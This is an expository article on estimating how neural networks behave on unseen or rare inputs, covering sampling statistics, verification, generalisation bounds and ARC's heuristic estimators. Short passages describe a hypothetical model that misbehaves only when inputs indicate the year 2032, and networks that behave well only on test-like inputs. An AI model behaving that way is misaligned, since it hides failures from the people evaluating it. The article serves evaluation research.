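# Heuristic estimates of neural network behaviour outside the training distribution

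## What is estimated and why sampling and proof fall short

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step on a large set of examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights then stay fixed, and the network returns an output for any input of the right format, whether or not the training examples included anything like it. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of animals will assign an animal label to an oil painting, an X-ray or a screen of static.

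People who rely on a neural network want to know what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. In principle the weights determine this, but a large network has billions of weights, there are far too many possible inputs to test, and nobody can prove much about how the network behaves on every input. Researchers therefore estimate its behaviour, and they have found several quite different ways to do so.

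### Three cases and four quantities

The training distribution is the source from which a network's training examples were drawn, including how often each input occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network received in training or testing and those it receives later. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the training and test distributions as P_tr(X, Y) and P_te(X, Y), where X is an input and Y its correct answer, and define a shift as any difference between the two. A shift can therefore change only the correct answers while the inputs stay the same. One of their examples is a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, where tastes differ.

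An unseen input can relate to the training distribution in three ways. It may be a fresh input from the same source, such as another photograph from the same collection. It may belong to the rare tail of that source, made up of inputs so infrequent that no test set of ordinary size contains one. Or it may come from a different source, as a painting does when the training set held only photographs. Fresh inputs are the easy case, because a held-out test set resembles them by construction. The other two cases are harder, and they are connected, since a change of source can make rare inputs common.

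People try to estimate four things about a network's behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution. The most familiar is shifted accuracy, the share of correct answers on inputs from a distribution other than the training distribution. Another is the probability of a rare output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines this as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where x is an input drawn from a distribution D, M is the model, and C is a test that returns 1 when an output has some property. The property might be that the output would cause serious harm.

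Another quantity to estimate is the network's output on one given input. Anyone who has both the network and the input can run it, so a prediction is useful only when it has to be made earlier, before the input arrives or before training has finished. The last thing to estimate is which of several rules the network follows. Suppose a classifier must separate waterbirds from land birds, and in the training photographs every waterbird has water behind it and no land bird does. A rule based on the bird's shape and a rule based on the background then give the same answer on every training image. The two rules disagree on a duck in a meadow, and anyone who knows which one the network uses can predict its answers on many such pictures.

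### The cost of sampling

The obvious way to estimate an average is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each, and average the results. This is called sampling, or the Monte Carlo method. If the true failure rate is p and the n draws are independent, the typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Estimating everyday accuracy figures this way takes little compute. With a failure rate near 10%, ten thousand runs give a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points.

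Rare failures are harder to measure by sampling, because the error has to be small compared with a tiny rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million runs. Few evaluators can pay for that many runs of a large language model, since a single run may produce pages of reasoning.

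Often the tester sees no failures at all. A network with failure rate p passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A network that fails on nine queries in ten thousand would still pass all 3,000 trials about 7% of the time. Bounding the rate below one in a billion at the same confidence takes about three billion trials without a failure.

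*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still produce no harmful answers 59% of the time. Common failures are easier to rule out, and 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to exclude a rate of 1% at the same confidence.

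All of this assumes independent trials, and test prompts are seldom independent. Test writers produce many variants from a few templates, and a model that handles one variant tends to handle the others. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but the direction of the error is clear, because related prompts make a clean record easier to get by luck.

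A random sample of n inputs gives almost no information about probabilities below about 1/n. Wu and Hilton point out that the sample average is then nearly always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Why tiny probabilities matter

Suppose a network fails exactly when its input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase or a particular combination of sensor readings. If one in ten million inputs from the test distribution contains the trigger, the failure rate is one in ten million. A tester who makes 3,000 runs will almost certainly see no failures, and even a million runs have about a 90% chance of showing none. If the distribution then shifts so that one input in a hundred contains the trigger, the failure rate rises 100,000-fold to 1%, even though the network's weights are unchanged. A service that answers a million queries a day would go from an average of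 one failure every ten days to 10,000 a day.

Real networks do have failures that depend on a narrow feature of the input. Kim and colleagues took school arithmetic problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with low reasoning effort. On one problem, about a juggler who has some blue golf balls, about 82% of the model's failures occurred when the fraction of golf balls that were blue was 2/7. In one such case, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The measured failure rate applies to the mix of fractions in the test, so a user whose problems contained many sevenths could expect a much higher rate.

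In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a more worrying trigger. A hypothetical model behaves well unless its input convincingly indicates that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect that the details do not fit. Tests would then include almost no convincing inputs, although the model would receive them routinely in 2032.

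A simple inequality underlies these examples. Let q(x) be the frequency of input x in the test source and p(x) its frequency in the new one. If p(x) is never more than r times q(x), the failure rate on the new source is at most r times the rate on the old. In the trigger example, r is 100,000. To promise at most 1% failures after a shift of that size, a tester must first establish a failure rate of at most one in ten million on the test source, which by the 3/n rule takes thirty million runs without a failure. If the new source produces inputs that the test source never does, no finite r exists and the inequality gives no bound. Kaur concludes that, in general, a clean test on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate on another unless the tester adds an assumption that links the two.

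### What a proof would offer

Formal verification avoids sampling. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines the task as showing, for a network f, a set of inputs and a property of outputs, that f(x) has the property for every x in the set. A successful proof covers infinitely many inputs, including those that would come up once in a trillion draws. The property is usually modest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the rules of the field's annual competition, gives an example of a single problem that consists of one image of a handwritten digit, a limit on how far the image may change, and a time limit for the proof.

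Even this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Every known method that always reaches an answer can take exponentially long. Faster methods push ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer, but the ranges become wider than the true ones. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let a and b each lie between −1 and 1, let one layer compute a + b and a − b, and let the next layer add the two results. The sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only ranges finds that a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2, but ignores that both depend on the same a and b, so it gives a range from −4 to 4 for the sum. Better methods track more of these dependencies but use more memory and time.

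The size of network that can be verified depends on the tool. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for general software verifiers at 64 to 512 neurons. Specialised tools can handle much larger networks, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for a sizeable image classifier, but Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Later sections discuss some proofs about small trained networks.

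Besides the obstacle of size, verification requires a mathematical definition of the set of inputs, such as "every pixel within 2% of this photograph". "Photographs from another country" doesn't qualify. For software in general, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes verification, which determines whether any input causes a failure, from reliability estimation, which estimates how much of the input distribution causes failures. Since a large network surely fails on some input, it is usually more useful to estimate how often it fails.

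Generalisation bounds are proofs of another sort. They limit how much worse a network can do on fresh inputs than on its training examples. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a family of bounds that rest on compression. If a file of L bits describes the network and training used n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

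for errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a classifier with a million weights at four bits each and a million training examples. The square root comes to about 1.18, so the theorem guarantees an error rate below 118%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that many standard bounds are vacuous for large language models, largely because of the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues escape by finding much shorter descriptions, and obtain informative bounds for language models with billions of weights.

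That is a real advance on what was possible a few years ago, but the theorem only bounds an average over new data from the same source as the training data. A trigger that appears once in ten million inputs barely changes that average, and the theorem does not cover data from a different source.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

A near-perfect training record does not by itself justify presuming that a network will behave well elsewhere. The bird classifier would have the same perfect record whether it had learned the shape rule or the background rule, so the record cannot be evidence for one over the other. Many other rules would also fit. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs, and if the training set fixes the answers to 10,000 of them, every way of filling in the other million or so fits the training data equally well.

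Training does not pick among these continuations at random, and networks often do well on inputs that were not in their training data. But something other than the list of correct answers must make one continuation likelier than another. Yu and colleagues insist that work on distribution shift must restrict the kind and degree of shift it considers, because no model can cope with test data that are nothing like its training data. This restriction is still necessary when inputs from the new source are available without their correct answers, as a formal result discussed later establishes.

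The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that accurately estimating a function's average is NP-hard in general, even when the function and the distribution are fully known. The center, which works on the theory of AI safety, aims instead for best guesses that are good enough to expose a dangerous model.

The methods in the following sections differ mainly in what they assume. Deriving an estimate from the weights assumes that quantities inside the network are uncorrelated until some argument shows otherwise. Extrapolating from samples assumes that the unseen tail continues the shape of the part already seen. Comparing many models assumes that a new network will fall on the same trend as earlier ones. Repeating a training run with different random starting weights shows how much the training data left open, provided the repeated runs are typical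 of the one that matters. Looking for the mechanism that produces a network's answers assumes that the same mechanism will still produce them when the inputs change.

For each kind of evidence, we need to know what it assumes about the unseen inputs and whether anyone has compared its estimates with the ground truth, meaning the true value obtained by a method too laborious for ordinary use. Wu and Hilton ran small language models on 2³² random inputs (more than four billion) to learn how often certain outputs occur, then allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs. In practice, such checks are possible only for small networks, or for shifts that have already happened and for which somebody has collected the correct answers. A method that passes them still has to work on the large network and the shift that nobody has seen.

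## Heuristic arguments: estimating a network's average output from its weights

A network's average output depends only on its weights and on how often each input occurs, so in principle we can calculate it from these without running the network. The calculation is easy wherever the network adds quantities, because E[X + Y] always equals E[X] + E[Y], where E[X] means the average value of X. Products are harder, because E[XY] equals E[X]E[Y] only when X and Y are uncorrelated. Nonlinear units raise the same difficulty, since their average output depends on how their inputs vary together. A large network has too many internal quantities for anyone to track how every pair varies together, let alone every group of three or four.

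### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often face this problem and still guess well. If they need E[XY] and know nothing about how X and Y are related, they use E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if someone points out a correlation. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) name this habit and ask whether a program could follow it reliably. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating much the same idea in 2012.

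The main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about one integer in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard, but if we treat the two events as independent, the chance is 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x up to one billion gives about 2.59 million pairs.

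The events are correlated. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1 then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, compared with 2/3 for an arbitrary number, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corresponding factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together the corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 3.425 million. The true number of twin prime pairs below one billion is 3,424,506, so the first guess was 24% too low and the corrected one is off by about 0.02%.

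The estimate used only the correlations that somebody had noticed, whereas a proof would have had to rule out any others. This makes the estimate much easier to obtain, but also means it can be badly wrong. For example, the same first step applied to x and x + 1 wrongly predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

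Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. For example, the simple estimate predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and the actual count of four is not very surprising. The second is the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. The probabilities a heuristic argument gives measure only chance, so a claim with probability 1 can still be false because of a correlation that everybody has missed.

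Such an oversight can be less obvious than the one about even numbers. Assuming independence, a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive integers, although solutions should be very sparse. A search up to one million finds none, and the heuristic gives that outcome a probability of about 5%. There are no solutions because an algebraic identity ties large solutions to smaller ones, and a careful analysis of this identity lowers the estimated probability of any solution from 1 to 0. However, the same assumption implies that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

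The same mistake is possible inside a network. Christiano and colleagues use small arithmetic circuits as stand-ins for networks. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent inputs, each with average 0 and variance 1. One unit computes z₁ + z₂, another computes 1 + z₂, and the output is their product. The two units have averages 0 and 1, so the presumption of independence gives an average output of 0. But both units contain z₂, so their product includes z₂², which has average 1. The other terms average 0, so the correct answer is 1.

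### Heuristic estimators and what they should satisfy

To turn this habit into an algorithm, Christiano and colleagues start from the proof checker, a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a number, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a proof checker, it always returns a best guess, even when it is given no arguments. People or other programs must supply the arguments, because the estimator does not search for them.

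A 2024 research summary from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a simple example, estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first argument is a calculation that the digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is a calculation that the digit for √102 is 4, which returns the estimate to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

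Most useful arguments would be less direct than this, and an estimator must combine them sensibly. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties, where Π stands for any set of arguments:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant: G(c | Π) = c.
- Estimates add up as averages do: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
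- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments leaves the estimate unchanged.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)G(Y | Π).

The requirements about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

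Even an ideal estimator would not meet the further requirement that each new argument bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

This happens here by bad luck, but someone who chooses the arguments can cause it deliberately. In a long sum of unknown terms, revealing only the positive ones can push the estimate far too high. Letting an opponent reveal negative terms in turn doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues construct a sum in which a third of the terms have a factor of 2 and the rest a factor of −1. Each argument for a high total then raises the estimate more than each opposing argument lowers it, so the estimate grows without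 limit although the true sum is finite. An estimate of a network's failure rate therefore depends on who chose the arguments and why.

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, which the next section describes, has all of them except respect for proofs. It lacks that one because of correlations it doesn't track. Suppose X, Y and Z have average 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Replacing the answer with 0 would hide the problem and discard the information that went into the estimate. A better default here is to set the covariance of X and Z to about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since two quantities that are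 both closely correlated with Y are probably correlated with each other. The estimated average is then 0.42. For correlations among larger groups of quantities, Christiano and colleagues knew of no comparable fix that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

### A failure with three conditions

Suppose a network fails only when three internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. With no further information, the presumption of independence gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Somebody then studies the weights and shows that whenever the first condition holds, the second does too, which raises the estimate to 10⁻¹². If a further argument shows that the first condition also implies the third, all three hold whenever the first does, and the estimate rises to 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the original. For a service that handles a million queries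 a day, the estimated failure rate has risen from one in almost three billion years to one a day.

In this example, a heuristic argument can distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from one of 10⁻¹², which no feasible number of samples could do. This is possible because the argument uses the probabilities of the separate conditions, each of which is far larger than the probability of the failure. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about logical circuits, where a short argument is often enough to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

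The first estimate is tiny because nobody has yet found a connection between the conditions. This is dangerous because a careless search of the weights would give the same number as a thorough one, so the estimate gives no sign of being wrong. Even an imperfect connection can matter. If each of the other conditions independently has a one in ten chance of holding when the first does, the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the original estimate.

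Sampling can catch the worst of these errors. By the 3/n rule, about three million runs without a failure would rule out a rate of 10⁻⁶. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸, the estimate depends almost entirely on the heuristic arguments. A proof based on just the three separate probabilities would not help much either, because they guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶.

The connection may also lie in the inputs. Fog, a power cut and a flooded road might be nearly unrelated in a driving system's training data but occur together in a storm. An estimate made for the training distribution then no longer applies, and someone has to recalculate it from a description of the new distribution, including how its features occur together. If such a description exists, the calculation needs no examples of the failure, which is the method's main appeal for inputs outside the training distribution.

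### What "mechanistic" means

ARC's researchers call estimates of this kind mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC explains that a mechanistic estimate never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate cannot use that as evidence that they are correlated in general.

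Winer's example comes from number theory. The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) = +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the integers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) after calculating λ for only m of them.

Say m is 1,000 and the calculated values add up to 60. Sampling divides the sum by m and gives 60/1,000 = 0.06. This treats the billion unchecked integers like the thousand checked ones. A mechanistic estimate can start from the presumption that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different integers are uncorrelated. Each unchecked integer then contributes 0 to the estimate, whatever the checked values are, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006.

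In this case the mechanistic estimate is much better than sampling. Sampling with 1,000 points has a typical error of about 0.03. If the values of λ behaved like independent coin flips, the true average would typically be about 0.00003 from zero, so an estimate of almost exactly zero would be about a thousand times more accurate. When Winer wrote in June 2026, nobody had proved that the values are uncorrelated, but he noted that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ over the first N integers grows at most slightly faster than √N, much like a sum of coin flips.

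The result would be reversed for a function that equals +1 at every integer for some reason nobody has noticed. After 1,000 checks, sampling gives the right answer, 1, while the mechanistic estimate is still about one in a million. It stays close to zero until somebody finds the reason and supplies it as an argument. Winer accepts that such estimators can perform terribly. ARC conjectures that whenever a presumption of independence fails, some argument would explain the failure and correct the estimate. Even if this is true, people might not find the argument in time.

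Winer gives up the inference from seen to unseen cases, which works well in ordinary statistics, because training has repeatedly adjusted the network's weights to make its behaviour look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them. A network that behaves well only when its input resembles a test will pass a thousand tests, and an estimator based on sampling will then predict that it behaves well on every other input. Under the mechanistic rule, the test results count as evidence only about the tested inputs, and the estimate for everything else has to come from the weights. Winer doesn't apply the rule to the outside world. An estimator may learn from samples how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, because nobody can deduce such frequencies from first principles and nothing has optimised them to deceive an evaluator.

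The term "mechanistic" has no formal definition, as Winer says. Christiano and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2022, when they called such reasoning "deductive" and sampling "inductive". Randomness doesn't distinguish the two, since a program can choose its test inputs by a fixed rule and still be sampling, and the mechanistic estimate of λ may choose its thousand integers at random. A more useful clue is that scrambling a program's code without changing its outputs doesn't change the answer sampling gives, whereas a deductive estimate has to use the program's structure. Even so, there may be no agreed way to decide whether a complicated method that mixes calculation with data counts as mechanistic.

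### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

The six properties leave a lot of freedom in how to combine arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for a further requirement that would narrow the choice. Its principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an analyst expects the next piece of evidence to raise an estimate, the estimate is already too low and the analyst should raise it now.

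They express the principle in two formulas. The first, iterated estimation, concerns a set of arguments Π and a smaller set Π′ contained in it:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G(Y | Π) is the estimate that the larger set would produce. The formula requires that the best prediction of this estimate from the smaller set alone equal the current estimate. In the square-root example, the estimate after the digit for √101 is 90.5. At that point, the predicted estimate after the digit for √102 should also be 90.5, even though that digit in fact lowers the estimate to 90.

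The other formula, error orthogonality, adds a second quantity X and two sets of arguments, Π₁ and Π₂, both contained in Π:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Here Y − G(Y | Π) is the error that remains after the estimator has used all the arguments in Π. The formula requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between this error and any estimate that uses only arguments from Π. Otherwise, the estimator could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X, and it should already have done so.

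Both formulas are easy to justify but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising when an expression is one of its own estimates and returning the value the formula requires, and its other estimates could still be unreasonable. The formulas also refer to G's estimates of its own output, so even the simplest equation that follows from them contains all of G's code. This makes them a poor guide for someone still trying to write that code.

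Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a version without self-reference, replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over a known distribution of problems. They required the estimator's errors to average zero and be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. They tested the idea on two problems and met obstacles in both.

One task was to estimate the average product of n correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables have three pairings, but twenty have 654,729,075. An argument can calculate part of this sum, and an estimator that receives two such arguments must combine them without counting shared pairings twice. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that finding the correct weights for even two partial sums is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical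 formula. They found a workable approximation, but its running time can become exponential when the partial sums overlap too much. They conjecture that no fast exact method exists, even among methods that combine the sums in more complicated ways.

The other problem was the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products for all possible choices. Three presumptions of independence give three quick estimates, one from the row totals, one from the column totals and one from the total of the whole matrix. Linear regression combines them so that the errors average out as required, but the combined estimate is sometimes negative for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. A more natural combination, the row estimate times the column estimate divided by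 the whole-matrix estimate, is never negative for such matrices, but its errors don't average out as required.

A more basic objection is that the requirement depends on the distribution of problems used for the average, and the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that average accuracy could not replace the original formulas, and they had no other version of the principle that satisfied them.

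As of October 2024, no known estimator met all the requirements. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe an algorithm from Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis that handles sums correctly and respects proofs about logical circuits, but uninformative arguments change its estimates. ARC's researchers have since worked mostly on a narrower goal, which they call the matching sampling principle. They try to find a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling for one type of network at a time.

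## Tests on networks with random weights

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, state the matching sampling principle for any computation that starts from a random input. ARC's researchers have tested it on untrained networks, whose weight matrices still hold the random numbers that a program assigns before training begins.

Networks with random weights are convenient to study because their weights are independent draws from a known distribution. They contain no learned structure, so the presumption of independence is about as safe as it can be. The researchers choose the input distribution and can write it down exactly. The networks are also small enough to run billions of times, which gives a reliable ground truth. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the work to a proof by induction.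 Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training.

The main results come from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies MLPs with L hidden layers of n units each. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by an n × n weight matrix and applies ReLU to every entry, and a final matrix produces the outputs. Every weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps values about the same size from layer to layer. Each input is a list of n independent standard normal numbers. The estimator receives the weights of one network and has to return the average of each output over all inputs.

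Sampling is the baseline for judging heuristic estimates. One run of a network of width n takes about n² multiplications per layer, and reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, so for a fixed number of layers the total time is proportional to n²/ε².

### Passing cumulants through the layers

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, describes the values in each layer by summary statistics called cumulants and calculates how the next operation changes them. It does this without running the network on any input.

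The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. For two variables,

E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y],

where κ[X] and κ[Y] are the means and κ[X, Y] is the covariance. The covariance is the part of E[XY] that the means leave unexplained. Cumulants of third and higher order continue the pattern, with each order accounting for what the lower orders leave unexplained in the average of a longer product. For a single variable, the third-order cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth-order one measures how heavy its tails are. A Gaussian has no cumulants above second order, so the higher ones measure departure from a Gaussian.

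The calculation starts with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and all other cumulants equal to 0. The effect of multiplying by a weight matrix W can be computed exactly. The means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant involves three units, so the third-order table has three dimensions, and W is applied along each of them.

The nonlinear step needs an approximation. If z is a standard normal variable, we can write

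ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

This is a Hermite expansion. The polynomials z, z² − 1 and z⁴ − 6z² + 3 are Hermite polynomials, and for a standard normal z each averages zero and is uncorrelated with the others. Cutting the series short at a given degree therefore gives the polynomial of that degree with the lowest mean squared error. Since the other terms average zero, the average of ReLU(z) is the constant term, 0.399.

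If z has mean 0 and variance 1 but isn't Gaussian, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 averages to the fourth-order cumulant of z. The expansion therefore shows how the cumulants of a nonlinear unit's input affect the mean of its output. Wu and colleagues prove a general formula of this kind, which gives the cumulants of any group of outputs as a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and input cumulants. Each unit has its own expansion, fitted to its mean and variance.

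The algorithm can't track cumulants of every order because the tables become too large. In a layer of 256 units, the covariance table has 65,536 entries, the third-order table about 17 million, and the fourth-order table about 4.3 billion. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants up to some order K and approximates nearly all higher-order cumulants by zero. This applies the presumption of independence again, this time to higher-order dependencies. The algorithm's final output is its estimate of the means after the last layer.

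### An example with two hidden units

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal inputs, and let h₁ = ReLU(Z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(Z₂). We want the average of the output, ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

If we pass only the means forward, h₁ and h₂ both have mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Their difference has mean 0, and ReLU(0) = 0, so the estimate is 0. This must be too low, because the output is never negative and is often positive.

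Adding variances improves the estimate a lot. Each hidden unit has variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The two units are independent, so their difference has variance 0.682 and standard deviation 0.826. If the difference were Gaussian, the average of its positive part would be 0.826/√(2π) ≈ 0.329.

The exact answer is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282. The difference h₁ − h₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average output is half the average size of the difference. Both units are zero on a quarter of inputs, and so is the difference. Exactly one unit is positive on half of inputs, and the difference there has average size 0.798. Both are positive on the remaining quarter, where the average size is 0.661. The average size over all inputs is therefore 0.564, and half of that is 0.282.

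The Gaussian estimate is about 17% too high because it ignores cumulants above second order. The third-order cumulants of h₁ and h₂ cancel in the difference, but the fourth-order ones add up to about 0.559. Including this in the Hermite expansion lowers the estimate to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error. Higher-order terms account for the rest.

Two units are a hard case because their difference is exactly zero on a quarter of inputs, which makes it far from Gaussian. The method works best on wide networks, where the fourth-order correction is much smaller. If 256 such units fed into the output, half of them added and half subtracted, the correction would shrink from 5% of the estimate to about 0.04%.

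### Repeated indices

A simple version of the algorithm fails even on wide networks. Suppose two hidden units receive Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c. The Hermite expansion gives the covariance of their outputs as

c/4 + c²/(4π) + …

For two different units in a random network, c is typically about 1/√n, which is 1/16 at a width of 256. The first term is then about 0.0156 and the second about 0.0003, so using only the first term gives an error of about 2%, and less in wider networks.

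The same formula with c = 1 gives the variance of a single unit, which is the unit's covariance with itself. The first term is now 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341, so the first term alone is 27% too low however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues call this the problem of repeated indices, since it arises whenever the same unit appears more than once in a cumulant. The errors don't average out, because a unit in the next layer adds up the variances of all n units before it, and the estimate of each one is too low.

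This mistake doesn't show up in the two-unit example because the low variance happens to cancel the error from the Gaussian assumption. With variances of 0.25, the difference has variance 0.5 and the Gaussian estimate is √0.5/√(2π) = 1/(2√π), which is exactly right. In a wide layer the Gaussian assumption is nearly correct, so the same mistake makes the estimate about 14% too low.

The algorithm fixes this by treating repeated units separately. It expands powers of ReLU(z), such as ReLU(z)², as well as ReLU(z) itself, and uses them to calculate cumulants of powers of the units' values, which Wu and colleagues call power cumulants. At K = 2, this gives the exact variance of every unit with a Gaussian input, while the covariances between different units still use the faster approximation. When K is odd, the algorithm also keeps one number that summarises the next order up. At K = 1 this number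 is the total variance, and including it changes the estimate in the two-unit example from 0 to 0.329.

Wu and colleagues tested these repairs by removing both and measuring the error on networks with four hidden layers. The full algorithm's error fell as the networks became wider, but without the repairs it stayed roughly constant, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Theorems and measurements

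Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the running time. Both hold the number of hidden layers fixed, let the width n grow, and ignore constant factors. They cover polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe the proofs extend to it. The error target ε may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some power of 1/n.

The first theorem states that cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling. The second theorem lowers the time to O(n/ε²), n times faster than sampling, when ε² is at most of order 1/n². The improvement comes from storing each table of third or higher order as a combination of smaller tables.

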